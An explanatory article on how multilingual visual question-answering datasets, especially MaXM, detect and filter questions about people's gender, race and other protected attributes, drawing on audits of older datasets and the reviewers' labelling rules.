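# Filtering sensitive questions about people from multilingual visual question-answering datasets

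## Visual question-answering data and the questions at issue

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Researchers train and test models for it on large datasets of photographs, questions and answers. Most of these datasets are in English, but some cover several languages (multilingual VQA). Many of the photographs show people, and some of the questions touch on a person's gender, race, age or disability. A question may ask what gender someone is, or it may call a grown woman "the girl". The label "responsible-AI-sensitive", or RAI-sensitive, for such questions comes from *MaXM* (Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues, 2022), a seven-language test built at Google. Its reviewers removed the sensitive questions they found.

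### What an item contains and how a model scores on it

A VQA item has three parts: an image, a question, and one or more accepted answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set the pattern that many later datasets follow. They had online workers write three questions for each picture and then had ten other people answer each question. People disagree even about simple things ("white", "tan" and "off-white" can all be fair answers to the same question), so the dataset keeps all ten answers, and the score depends on how many people agreed with the model:

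accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

An answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, two thirds if two did, one third if one did, and nothing if nobody did. Before comparing two answers, the scoring program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. They must then match exactly.

Changpinyo and colleagues use a simpler rule, counting an answer as right only if it matches an accepted answer. Exact matching works well enough for one-word answers but badly for sentences. In an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), a model that describes a person as apparently content, possibly enjoying the moment, may get no credit because the list of accepted answers has a different word. Some newer evaluations therefore use a language model to judge whether an answer means the same thing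 as an accepted one.

### Where the questions come from

The oldest method is to have people write the questions. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers about a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects, scenes, expressions and poses, and asked them to stump it with a question any human could easily answer from the picture. This was a sensible way to get hard questions, but it also encouraged writers to ask about things a picture only hints at. One published example is "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" Some later projects give tighter instructions. The native speakers who wrote questions about Southeast Asian photographs for *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) had to avoid questions that could not be answered from the image alone, such as "What is her name?"

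Software can also generate the questions. *M³-VQA* (2026) sorts the automatic methods into templates filled from a database, trained models that work from free text, and large language models. Templates can also draw on a scene description, a structured list of the objects in a picture and their relationships. *AutoViVQA* (2026), a Vietnamese dataset, uses language models to write and check the questions.

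Generation from captions matters most here because MaXM used it. A program picks a phrase in the caption as the answer and turns the rest into a question. For the caption "A girl is holding a red umbrella," picking "a red umbrella" produces the question "What is the girl holding?", while picking "a girl" produces "Who is holding the umbrella?" The caption writer's word for the person appears in the first question and is the accepted answer to the second. Nobody decided to ask about gender in either case, and if the caption writer misjudged the person, the mistake carries over into the question or answer.

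The remaining method is translation. According to Changpinyo and colleagues, human translators put 12,578 English questions into seven other languages for the xGQA dataset, while the expected answers stayed in English. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model translates questions that people wrote, then produces new answers from the image and the translated question. Dataset builders often mix methods. MaXM's questions began as captions in several languages, went through English and ended up in seven languages. Translation carries over any assumptions about a person in the original wording, and a language that marks gender more heavily may add new ones.

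### Protected attributes, premises and grounding

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. The list varies by country. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. In the United States, the list in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* includes genetic information, which the British list lacks, and omits marriage. It also protects people from age discrimination only if they are 40 or older, whereas the British Act covers any age group.

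Dataset builders adopt these lists of protected characteristics without the legal test that goes with them. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and a question about a stranger's photograph does not in itself do that. Builders use the lists more to identify subjects on which a careless guess can do harm.

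A premise is what a question takes for granted. In *The Promise of Premise*, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017) give the example "What brand of racket is the man holding?", which implies that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that the man is holding it. They distinguish premises about an object's presence (a man), an object's attribute (a tall man) and a relation between objects (a man kicking a ball). Earlier, in *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) had pointed out that "What is the girl wearing?" makes sense only for an image with a girl in it. If there is no girl, the question has a false premise.

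Questions about people call for two refinements. The first is to distinguish false premises from unsupported ones. If a question mentions a "girl", a photograph of a fifty-year-old woman contradicts the word, so the premise is false. A photograph of someone in a hooded raincoat, seen from behind, neither confirms nor contradicts it, so the premise is unsupported. The second refinement is to separate the claims within a noun. "Girl" implies that a person is present, that the person is female and that she is a child, but the scheme of Mahendru and colleagues records such nouns as a single premise about presence, just like "cat" or "sky". When the photograph shows a grown woman, the claim about age is false, though the other two may be true.

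A visually grounded question is one that can be answered from the image. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, describe the opposite case, in which the image holds no definite and unambiguous evidence for an answer. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, use "answerability" to mean whether the image gives enough evidence to answer, which is nearly the same idea.

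A question can need the image without being grounded in it. The question about 20/20 vision needs an image because it concerns a particular person, but a photograph will rarely settle it. By contrast, "What is the capital of Argentina?", an example from Ray and colleagues, needs no image. The annotators (the people who write, check or label dataset items) for *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) label separately whether an item requires the image and whether the image supports the answer. A builder who checks only whether a question needs the image will let through many questions that the image cannot answer.

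### Asking for an attribute and assuming one

The answer to "What gender is the rider?" is a protected attribute, so rewording the question cannot remove the attribute without making it a different question.

A question can be visually grounded and still have a false premise. Suppose a photograph shows an adult woman holding an umbrella, and the question is "What is the girl holding?" The answer, "umbrella", is visible and correct, but the question wrongly assumes that the woman is a girl. Most people would simply answer it, perhaps without noticing the word "girl", and exact matching gives full marks to a model that does the same. A benchmark can score the premise instead. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) includes questions about where an absent object stands in relation to a present one, and a model earns credit only by rejecting the premise or pointing out that the object is not there. Under exact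 matching, a model that objected to "girl" in the umbrella question would get no credit unless the dataset's builder had included such a correction among the accepted answers.

The same question raises little objection, however, when the photograph shows a small girl standing next to her father. The word "girl" identifies which of the two people the question is about, and nobody could answer it if "person" were used instead. Under the MaXM guidelines, such a question is acceptable if the reviewer can confirm the premise from the image.

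Nobody can confirm gender from a photograph, which is a reason to read "girl" here as perceived gender, the gender an observer assigns from appearance. On that reading, the premise is plainly true when almost any observer would assign the same gender. It could still be wrong about the person, but the question does not ask anyone to work out her identity.

### Why a builder might object

The most basic objection is that an image cannot show who someone is. *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for finding bias in image datasets, uses "male" and "female" only for how people appear to others, on the grounds that a picture shows neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth. In February 2020, Google gave a similar reason for removing the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes a spokesperson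 saying that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance".

Race raises the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that a race label assigned from a photograph records the annotator's perception. Researchers can accept this and still use such labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) label perceived gender and race across a huge web dataset to audit it for bias, and they stress that their race labels rest on visual cues and not on how people identify themselves. A VQA item usually has no such warning, only a question such as "What gender is the rider?" and an answer such as "male".

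Another objection is that the accepted answer records a guess as a fact. The data doesn't distinguish an answer like "male", which is a judgement about a stranger, from one like "umbrella", which is visible in the picture. Hirota and colleagues explain that when the picture offers no evidence, annotators fall back on their preconceptions, so their guesses tend to follow stereotypes. One of their examples is the question "What is the woman thinking?" Researchers then measure models against these answers, including the stereotyped ones.

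The scoring rule raises another objection, because it rewards models for guessing. Suppose ten people answer "What gender is the rider?" for a photograph of a motorcyclist in a full helmet, and six write "male", three write "female" and one writes "can't tell". Under the rule of Agrawal and colleagues, a model gets full marks for either "male" or "female", but a third of the marks for "can't tell", the only reply the photograph supports. He and Chen hypothesize that training also encourages guessing, since standard methods mostly reward producing an answer whether or not the evidence is there.

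These objections are much weaker against "What is the girl holding?" when it is asked about a grown woman, because the accepted answer contains no guess about anyone. The question still misdescribes a real person, and a model that answers without correcting the description gets full marks. Calling a grown woman a girl can also sound belittling. These problems are worth fixing, but they are less serious than recording someone's race from a snapshot, and changing one word fixes them.

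### Training data and test data

Builders normally split a dataset into a training part and a test part, and filtering serves a different purpose in each. Researchers use the training part to adjust a model until its answers resemble the accepted ones, then measure its performance on the test part, which was not used in training.

Models can learn unintended habits from their training questions. Hirota and colleagues give the example of models that answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana in a picture, because "yellow" was nearly always the right answer in training. Models can learn stereotyped answers about women or men in the same way, and removing questions with such answers from the training data removes some of the examples they would learn from.

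Filtering a test does not change the model. It makes the score a better measure, because guesses about identity no longer count as correct, but the test also covers less. Once the builder has deleted every question like the one about the rider, a model could score perfectly and still call every helmeted motorcyclist male when a user asks. MaXM is a test-only benchmark, so researchers may measure models on it but not train on it. Changpinyo and colleagues name VQA 2.0, an older English dataset, and its translations as the default training data, and MaXM's reviewers did not influence what that data contains.

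### What a builder can do with a flagged question

Once a reviewer has flagged a question, the builder has four options.

- Keep it as it stands. This suits "What is the girl holding?" when the picture plainly shows a girl.
- Rewrite it. "Girl" becomes "woman", or "person" if the picture shows only one. Rewriting can extend to the answers, for instance by accepting "can't tell" for the rider. An accepted answer of that sort, which declines the question or corrects its premise, is an abstention answer.
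- Delete it. This is the obvious course for a question about someone's race, and a wasteful one where a single word was at fault.
- Label it. The question stays in the dataset with a tag, and later users can leave it out or report a separate score for it.

Dataset builders can combine labelling and deletion. The MaXM reviewers gave sensitive questions a separate label, and the team then filtered those questions out. If a builder publishes the labelled questions instead, other people can disagree with the reviewer, but the offending questions stay in circulation.

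## What datasets contain when nobody filters them

Nobody appears to have checked the big English VQA datasets for protected attributes before releasing them, judging by their published methods. In 2022, Hirota and colleagues audited five of them: Visual Genome, Visual7W, VQA 2.0, GQA and OK-VQA (whose questions need outside knowledge as well as the picture). All five use photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the audit covers several ways of producing questions but only one source of images.

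The team used word lists to select the relevant questions. A question counted as being about women if it contained "woman", "girl", "she" or a similar word and no word for a man, and the reverse for men. The team excluded questions with both kinds of word or neither. These labels record perceived gender. For race, the team selected only questions containing "race" or "ethnicity". It then counted the questions, measured which answers went with which gender, and read more than 300 gendered questions from each dataset and every question selected for race.

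### Two questions about men for every question about women

| Dataset | Questions examined | About men | About women | Men to women | Gendered share | Naming race or ethnicity | Share naming race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 1.7 million | 111,286 | 56,013 | 2.0 | 9.8% | 619 | 0.036% |
| Visual7W | 327,000 | 10,641 | 5,030 | 2.1 | 4.8% | 74 | 0.023% |
| VQA 2.0 | 658,000 | 64,990 | 31,690 | 2.1 | 14.7% | 799 | 0.12% |
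| GQA | 4.3 million | 296,242 | 178,518 | 1.7 | 11.0% | 85 | 0.002% |
| OK-VQA | 14,000 | 868 | 443 | 2.0 | 9.4% | 30 | 0.21% |

The GQA row covers a random sample of about a fifth of the dataset, and the VQA 2.0 row leaves out the test split, whose answers are not public.

Gendered questions make up about one in seven questions in VQA 2.0 and one in twenty in Visual7W, and men outnumber women roughly two to one in almost every dataset. The photographs probably explain most of this imbalance. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2022 audit, sampled COCO pictures showing one person and kept the original proportions. The sample had 538 men and 267 women, about the same ratio as in the questions.

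Their sample from VisualCoT, a newer dataset that adds reasoning steps to GQA questions, was even more lopsided, with 804 questions about men and 264 about women. They kept only single-person pictures, one question per picture, and only questions whose gendered words they could swap for neutral ones. Because of this selection, the rise from 1.7 to one in GQA to about three to one in VisualCoT does not show a trend, but the skew clearly persists.

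### Which answers go with which gender

To find answers tied to one gender, Hirota and colleagues adapted a bias score from earlier work:

bias score = M ÷ (M + r × W)

An answer's score is M ÷ (M + rW), where M is the number of times the answer appears for questions about men, W is the number for questions about women, and r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score near 1 means the answer is associated with men, a score near 0 means it is associated with women, and 0.5 means it is equally common for both after adjusting for the number of questions. In VQA 2.0, r is 64,990 ÷ 31,690 ≈ 2.05. "Skateboarding" appears 835 times for men and 60 times for women, so its score is 835 ÷ (835 + 2.05 × 60) ≈ 0.87. Without r, the score would be 0.93, partly because the dataset has more questions about men.

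Sports dominate the answers tied to men in VQA 2.0. None of the twenty answers most tied to women is a sport, while wine, knife and cake all lean towards women. The team also applied the formula to OK-VQA's question categories and found that science, vehicles and sports leaned towards men, and geography, weather and cooking towards women. The category result deserves little weight because the 443 questions about women average only about 44 for each of the ten categories.

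Each item can be correct even when the score is high. If the picture shows a man on a skateboard, "skateboarding" is the right answer, and a reviewer reading items one at a time would have no reason to delete it. Filtering out sensitive questions therefore does very little to reduce this kind of skew. The team worries that models will learn to ignore rarer combinations, such as a woman on a snowboard. But they concede that the real gender ratio among snowboarders is hard to know, and that models might stay biased even if the counts were equal.

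### Questions that name race

Questions that name race or ethnicity are rare, at 799 of the 658,000 in VQA 2.0. This count is rough. It leaves out "What ethnic group is the man from?", which contains neither search word but is one of the audit's examples of racial stereotyping. It may also include some questions about horse races, since the team had to drop "horse" when it tallied the answers.

Two of the percentages that Hirota and colleagues report don't match the counts. They report 0.43% for Visual Genome, but 619 out of 1.7 million is about 0.04%. For Visual7W they report 0.05%, but the counts work out to 0.023%.

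This matters because they use the shares to argue that careful construction keeps race questions out. They say Visual7W has few because its writers were told to ask visually grounded questions and its reviewers removed bad ones, while Visual Genome, VQA 2.0 and OK-VQA have more. Visual Genome's share is almost nine times Visual7W's in the printed figures, but 1.6 times in the recomputed ones.

Even that gap may only mean that Visual7W has fewer questions about people. Visual7W has 4.7 questions that name race or ethnicity for every 1,000 gendered questions, and Visual Genome has 3.7. The counts are therefore not evidence that Visual7W's reviewers removed race questions in particular. Measured this way, GQA still has almost no such questions, and VQA 2.0 still has a higher rate. OK-VQA has the highest rate, but it is based on 30 questions.

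The answers to these questions are also skewed. In VQA 2.0, "White" or "Caucasian" appears 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African". About 65% of the nationalities that annotators gave alongside "Black" or "African" were American, which the team sees as a sign of an American outlook. Counting "African American" as a nationality inflates that figure somewhat.

### What the harmful items look like

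Some questions are objectionable whatever the answer. "What are her measurements?" is a sexual remark about a stranger; the recorded answers are "good", "queen" and "small". Another question, about what makes the skin of a girl in a blue shirt "so dark", implies that lighter skin is normal and that hers needs explaining.

More often, only the answers are harmful. Asked what two women are talking about, annotators answered "men", "hair" and "shopping". The answer to "Why is the woman surfing?" is "to burn off calories", while a man crossing the road is said to be going "to work". One question about race has the answer "White", although the photograph shows only someone's fingertips. "Oriental", which US federal law stopped using in 2016, appears 23 times as an answer in VQA 2.0.

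Hirota and colleagues found items like these in VQA 2.0, OK-VQA and Visual Genome, and none in Visual7W or GQA. They print examples but no tally, so we can't tell from the audit how common such items are. Finding none in 300 questions also doesn't rule them out. Even if the 300 were a random sample, about 1% of the gendered questions could still be harmful, or some 150 in Visual7W and several thousand in GQA.

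### Do annotators guess because the picture gives no answer?

The examples of the fingertips and the women's conversation both fit the team's explanation that annotators fill gaps in the evidence with stereotypes. The comparison between datasets is harder to interpret because their builders did several things differently.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Who answered | Check on finished items | Stereotyped items found |
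|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Online workers | Ten other workers | None reported | Yes |
| OK-VQA | Online workers | Five other workers | None reported | Yes |
| Visual Genome | Online workers | The question's writer | Vote on correctness | Yes |
| Visual7W | Online workers | The question's writer | Vote on answerability | No |
| GQA | Software | Software | Fixed vocabulary | No |

Visual Genome and Visual7W make the most useful comparison, because Visual7W's items are a subset of Visual Genome's. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports that writers were told to avoid speculative questions and to ask only what the image would answer, although the audit describes the dataset as lacking a filter for visual grounding. Three workers then voted on each item, and it stayed if at least two found it factually correct. For *Visual7W* (2015), Zhu, Groth and colleagues instead had three workers vote on whether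 an average person could tell the answer from the image. That is a much better test for an answer like "to burn off calories", which nobody can check.

The acceptance rates support this explanation. Visual7W's workers passed 92% of "what" questions but only 63% of "why" questions, and all the gender examples that the audit prints from Visual Genome are "why" questions. Still, a sample of 300 could easily have missed a few such questions that the workers passed.

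*GQA* (2019) describes software that built the dataset's questions and answers from a cleaned vocabulary of 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations. A motive such as burning off calories has no obvious place in that vocabulary, whether or not the picture shows it, so GQA is less likely to include questions about motives. But human annotators chose the underlying words for the people in the pictures, and 11% of GQA's questions contain a gendered word.

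For VQA 2.0, the instructions given to workers are another likely cause, which the audit does not consider. Agrawal and colleagues, whose dataset VQA 2.0 extends, told their workers to answer as most other people would. If a question called for speculation, workers were to give an answer "that most people would agree on", and if they didn't know, their "best guess". A stereotype is often the guess that a worker expects others to share. Workers who ignored the instructions could also have their work rejected.

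Few workers declined to answer. In the list of common answers that Agrawal and colleagues published, "unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" account for about 3,500 of some 2.5 million answers, or one in 700. "Asian" appears 938 times. Workers could rate separately whether they thought their answer was correct, but the accuracy formula does not use this rating.

The builders knew that some questions were ambiguous, and *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) gives "What is the person looking at?" as an example. The audit lists a nearly identical question, "What is he looking at?", as stereotyped because the picture doesn't show what the man sees and some annotators answered "girl" or "woman".

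*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), a dataset of questions from blind people, gave workers nearly identical instructions but let them reply "Unanswerable". Giving the same pictures and questions to two groups of workers, only one of which could give that reply, would show how much of the stereotyping comes from the instructions. The 2022 audit compared finished datasets, so it could not isolate the effect of the instructions.

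One of the audit's examples doesn't fit the explanation. A woman stands in front of a mirror with a camera, and the question is what the girl in the picture is doing. The picture shows the answer, and the accepted answers include both "take selfie" and "flirt". Annotators evidently bring stereotypes even to questions that the picture answers, and checking whether a question is answerable would not filter out this item.

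### Discouraging race questions, and three cheaper remedies

Hirota and colleagues conclude that questions about race should be discouraged, at least in VQA datasets. They argue that appearance rarely settles someone's race and that fixed racial categories never fit everyone. The argument is persuasive, and following it would sacrifice little data, since removing every question that names race or ethnicity would take out 0.12% of VQA 2.0. They do not propose the same for gendered questions, whose removal would take out 14.7%.

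For harmful items in general they think manual filtering would be ideal but too expensive for large datasets. They suggest three cheaper measures.

- Train a model to spot questions that the image cannot answer, and use it as a first pass before people review the rest. Someone would have to label training examples for it.
- Give annotators ethical instructions, which VQA projects seldom do.
- Run a platform where users report harmful items and the developers decide whether to remove them.

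They tested none of these. The first should catch the fingertips but would miss "flirt". Ethical instructions seem likely to help most for the effort, because the old instructions called for guesses so directly. The ethical instructions would work better alongside an "Unanswerable" option. Users can report any problem they notice through a reporting platform, but usually only after people have trained models on the data.

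### Newer data and the models trained on it

Later studies support the concern about skewed training data, but those described here did not look for harmful VQA questions. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues audited 400 million web images with their accompanying text and found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern were disproportionately linked with crime and other negative content. They could also predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two widely used models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, from how often things occurred together in the data. Neither is a VQA model (CLIP matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion generates images), but the result makes it harder to dismiss lopsided counts as harmless.

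Text written by language models has the same problem. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared COCO's human captions with three sets that language models had written or expanded. For each kind of object, they measured the difference between how often captions mentioned it for pictures of men and for pictures of women. The average gap was 7.0 percentage points in the human captions and 24.9 in the most detailed machine-written set. The machine-written captions also got the person's gender wrong 1.4% to 3.2% of the time, and any questions generated from them would carry over those errors.

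The evidence on VQA models is more reassuring. Xiang and colleagues gave three models 2,112 questions, half about men and half about women, after replacing words like "man" with "person". If the models had learned to neglect women, they should have made more mistakes on the women's half. One model's error rate was 0.3 percentage points higher for women, while the other two had error rates 1.6 and 6.4 points higher for men. Most of the questions could be answered from the picture, such as "sitting or standing?", so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to "What is the woman thinking?"

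## How MaXM generated and reviewed its questions

Hirota and colleagues thought manual filtering too expensive for large datasets, but a test set needs far fewer questions than a training set. Software wrote MaXM's 2,142 questions, few enough for native speakers of its seven languages (English, French, Hindi, Hebrew, Romanian, Thai and Chinese) to review afterwards. Changpinyo and colleagues first described the dataset in 2022 and published the final paper in 2023, with their instructions to reviewers in an appendix.

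### From a caption to a question

MaXM's pipeline started with captions written by people. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal and Pont-Tuset, 2022) introduced 261,375 captions in 36 languages. MaXM used seven of those languages, with between 7,123 and 8,562 captions in each. The software then worked in four steps.

1. It translated the caption into English, unless the caption was already in English.
2. It turned phrases in the English caption into question-answer pairs. Another model then answered each question from the caption alone. If that answer didn't match the original phrase, the software dropped the pair.
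3. It translated the remaining questions and answers into the target language.
4. It looked for the translated answer in the original caption and dropped the pair if the answer wasn't there. Yes/no questions skipped this check, since captions rarely contain the word "yes".

In one published example, a Chinese caption means "Japanese ramen with tomato". The software generated the question "What is the name of the dish with tomato in it?", with the answer "ramen", and the question "What is a common addition to japanese ramen?", with the answer "tomato". Both pairs passed because their answers, translated into Chinese, appear in the caption.

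A reviewer kept the question about the dish's name, added "in the photo", and also accepted two longer names for the dish. The question about common additions was rejected as Incorrect. It can be answered without the photo, and a caption about one bowl can't show that tomato is a common addition to ramen.

Across the seven languages, the software generated about 3.4 million English pairs, and the check in step 2 removed just under a third of them. The check in step 4 removed almost nothing in English, which needed no translation. It removed 61% in the other six languages combined, largely because of poor translations, such as Romanian adjectives with the wrong gender ending. Changpinyo and colleagues' separate percentages for those six languages look unreliable because each seems to divide one language's count by another's (French by Chinese, for instance), a problem that doesn't affect the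 combined figure.

### Why the automatic checks miss sensitive questions

About 1.07 million pairs remained, and no step up to that point had used the photographs. The checks in steps 2 and 4 only test whether a pair agrees with the text of its caption. For example, from a French caption meaning "A man is riding a bicycle", the software might write "What gender is the rider?" with the answer "man". A model that reads the English caption will also answer "man", so the pair passes step 2. The French answer, "homme", appears in the French caption, so the pair passes step 4 as well.

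The checks also fail to catch false assumptions in a question. For "What is the girl holding?", step 4 checks only for the answer, "umbrella", in the caption. Step 2 uses the whole question, but compares it with a caption that also contains "girl". If the photograph shows a grown woman, nothing in the pipeline can reveal the mistake.

The pipeline also has no good way to produce abstention answers such as "can't tell", because every answer other than yes or no has to appear in the caption, and few captions contain such phrases.

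Changpinyo and colleagues acknowledge that captions may contain mistakes and biases, which their models could amplify. They credit the automatic checks and human review with making the questions more correct and fluent. That credit is fair for many translation errors, but some obviously invented details still passed the automatic checks. For example, reviewers received a Hindi question about whether there was a car crash "in the video", although the item was a photograph. The team relied on people to spot sensitive questions, a task it lists as hard for automated models.

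### Questions generated to have the answer "no"

Captions seldom describe what is missing from a picture, so the four steps produced few questions with the answer "no". To add more, the team trained a second question generator, which takes a caption and a chosen answer ("yes", "no" or "none") and writes a matching question directly in the target language. Changpinyo and colleagues do not describe any automatic check on these questions.

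Reviewers did not go through all of them either. The team asked them only to label Correct and Almost Correct questions with "no" answers. Reviewers have to read a question before calling it Correct, so this is a smaller problem for the review than for the statistics. The instruction did not require them to record the questions they passed over, and some of those may well have been sensitive. For example, the team treats "Is there a woman in the photo?" as sensitive, and a yes/no generator could easily produce it.

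### The reviewer's labels

Each row of a reviewer's worksheet held an image, a question and an answer. Changpinyo and colleagues published the instructions, which define six labels for the question.

| Label | When it applies | What happened to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It makes sense, suits the image, and is neither Ambiguous nor RAI-sensitive | Kept unchanged |
| Almost Correct | Only its wording needs work | Rewritten and kept |
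| Incorrect | It makes no sense or does not suit the image | Deleted |
| Ambiguous | It is so subjective that answers would vary widely, as with "Is the room tidy?" | Deleted |
| RAI | It breaks the rules on protected attributes | Deleted |
| Collection | It has many different right answers, as with "What is on the table?" when the table holds more than three things | Kept, with the label |

Unlike the other labels, Collection concerns scoring. These questions are reasonable, but exact matching handles long lists badly. The team kept them partly to encourage work on better scoring.

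To suit its image, a question had to be answerable from the image but not without it. Reviewers were to reject questions that required specialist knowledge ("How fast can this type of plane go?"), questions that only the photographer could answer ("Is it my son's birthday?"), and questions in which it was unclear what "they" referred to. These general rules would already exclude much of what the 2022 audit found in older datasets. For example, a reviewer could reject a question about what two women are discussing because the image doesn't show the answer, without considering gender.

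Under MaXM's instructions for answers, reviewers entered "N/A" as the answer's rating if they had marked the question Ambiguous, Incorrect or RAI. They did not have to supply a correct answer for these questions, which also removed the pressure to guess that workers on the original VQA dataset faced.

A sensitive question can never be labeled Correct, even if the picture seems to answer it clearly. According to the appendix, it isn't necessarily Incorrect either. A separate label makes sense because if reviewers had marked sensitive questions Incorrect, nobody could later have separated them from the questions that made no sense.

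### Rewriting instead of deleting

Almost Correct was mainly for bad grammar, odd word choices and similar faults. But Changpinyo and colleagues also invited reviewers to use it when removing sensitive terms, and gave "an African kid" as an example. For a question like "What is the African kid eating?", a reviewer could delete "African" and keep the rest. Reviewers could also use Almost Correct when a question made a wrong or unclear assumption about someone's gender or age. If a question asked for a protected attribute, they had to mark it as RAI instead.

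This rule is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the label's definition, since an Almost Correct question is supposed to be Correct apart from its wording, and a sensitive question isn't Correct. Reviewers could treat the repair as an exception.

Reviewers may either flag a question that contains a racial term or remove the term, and they may either flag or fix a question that makes a doubtful assumption. The instructions don't specify which option to prefer. Two reviewers could therefore agree about what is wrong with "What is the African kid eating?", yet one might delete the question and the other repair it. A dataset builder who copied these rules would do better to ask for a repair whenever one is possible, which would save more questions and make the reviewers' decisions easier to compare.

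The labels also don't record why a question was edited. A question edited to remove the word "African" gets the same label as one edited to add a missing preposition. Reviewers marked about 480 questions as Almost Correct in the sample described below, and the published figures don't show how many of those edits involved protected attributes. Even a full count of RAI labels would therefore understate how many sensitive questions the software generated.

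### The second round

After the first review, annotators put the answers to yes/no, number and colour questions into a standard form. For all other questions, at least two further annotators per language added as many correct answers as they could without making any answer too long. A Thai question about where some boats are received ten accepted answers.

Raters then checked the items again with the longer lists of answers. They removed questions that were still Ambiguous or sensitive, as well as items with inappropriate images. It made sense to check again at this stage because an added answer can make an acceptable item break the rules. For example, "Who is holding the umbrella?" is acceptable under MaXM's rules if the answer is "a woman", but adding "an Asian woman" breaks the rule against naming a person's race. Changpinyo and colleagues do not say whether the second round caught cases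 like this or mostly questions that the first round had missed.

The main text says that raters filter out sensitive questions, while a passage in the appendix says only that the team marks them. The simpler reading is that reviewers marked the questions and the team then deleted them. The caption to the published examples supports this reading, since it describes the examples as both flagged and filtered out. Read alone, the appendix passage could also mean that the released dataset still contains sensitive questions with a label attached.

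### Label shares by language

Changpinyo and colleagues report how reviewers labelled a random sample of questions from the four-step pipeline. The sample excludes the "yes", "no" and "none" questions, which were generated separately. The last column gives the size of the released dataset, which includes such questions.

| Language | Questions rated | Correct | Almost Correct | Incorrect | Questions released |
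|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 377 | 62.6% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 298 |
| French | 389 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 21.9% | 293 |
| Hindi | 400 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 294 |
| Hebrew | 365 | 61.6% | 22.5% | 15.9% | 315 |
| Romanian | 440 | 59.1% | 9.3% | 31.6% | 333 |
| Thai | 401 | 47.4% | 27.9% | 24.7% | 302 |
| Chinese | 391 | 51.9% | 25.1% | 23.0% | 307 |

In six of the seven languages, 75% to 84% of questions were Correct or Almost Correct, a respectable result for software that never used the image. Romanian was lower, at 68.4%, although the team reported in its summary that every language reached at least 75%.

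Translation cannot explain all of the failures. Reviewers rejected a fifth of the English questions, which were not translated, and only Hebrew had a lower share of Incorrect questions. Translation may affect wording more. Reviewers rewrote over a quarter of the Thai and Chinese questions, but they also rewrote more of the English questions than of the French, Hindi or Romanian ones. Some of this variation could come from how strict each language's reviewers were about style.

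Reviewers found fewer problems with the answers than with the questions. Among the questions they kept, they judged between 2.0% (Hebrew) and 9.9% (Thai) of the answers Incorrect, and they corrected those answers without discarding the questions.

### The missing counts

Changpinyo and colleagues give unusually detailed rules for finding sensitive questions, but they do not report how many questions their reviewers flagged as sensitive, or in which languages. They also do not report how many people rated each question or how often reviewers agreed about a label.

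The number of sensitive questions can't be worked out from the published figures. In every language the shares for Correct, Almost Correct and Incorrect add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so nothing is left for Ambiguous or RAI. The team may have counted flagged questions as Incorrect, which would fit the main text's short definition of Incorrect as anything that is not Correct. In that case the sample could contain at most 644 sensitive questions out of 2,763, or 23%. The true number is probably far lower, since Incorrect also covers nonsensical questions and questions that need no image. The team may equally have excluded flagged questions before calculating the shares, or caught most of them in the second round.

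Subtracting the number of released questions from the number that passed the first round doesn't give the number removed in the second round either. The final dataset has 2,142 questions, 23 more than the 2,119 rated Correct or Almost Correct in the first round, even though the second round removed some. This is presumably because the team added questions from the "no" generator.

Counts of flagged questions for each language would still be hard to compare, because each of MaXM's seven languages has its own questions, based on its own captions, rather than translations of a shared set. Some languages therefore have more questions about people than others. Questions that begin with "who" in their English version make up 9.2% of the Hindi part of the released dataset and 1.5% of the Romanian part, or roughly 27 questions against 5. If Hindi reviewers had flagged more questions than Romanian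 reviewers, they might have been stricter, or they might have seen more questions about people. To show which, the team would have had to report the number of questions about people as well as the number flagged.

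## The rules for what counts as sensitive, tested on examples

Changpinyo and colleagues printed five deleted questions as examples. Without counts, these are the best evidence of how MaXM's reviewers applied their rules. Three of the deletions follow easily from the written instructions. The other two, in French and Hebrew, are harder to explain, and are worth examining first for anyone who wants to reuse the rules.

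### The rules as a procedure

The instruction sheet lists the protected attributes and then gives several rules about them, but no order in which to apply the rules. The order matters because a question can pass one rule and fail another. "What race is the boy in the photo?" may be quite right to assume a boy, and it still asks for his race. The rules of Changpinyo and colleagues work best in this order:

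1. Check whether the question is about a person. If it isn't, skip the other steps.
2. Check whether it asks someone to predict or describe a trait of a protected group. If it does, mark it RAI, whatever the image shows.
3. Look for words that name a person's race, such as "African" or "Asian", in both the question and the answer. Remove the word or mark the question RAI. "A black person" and "a dark-skinned person" can stay.
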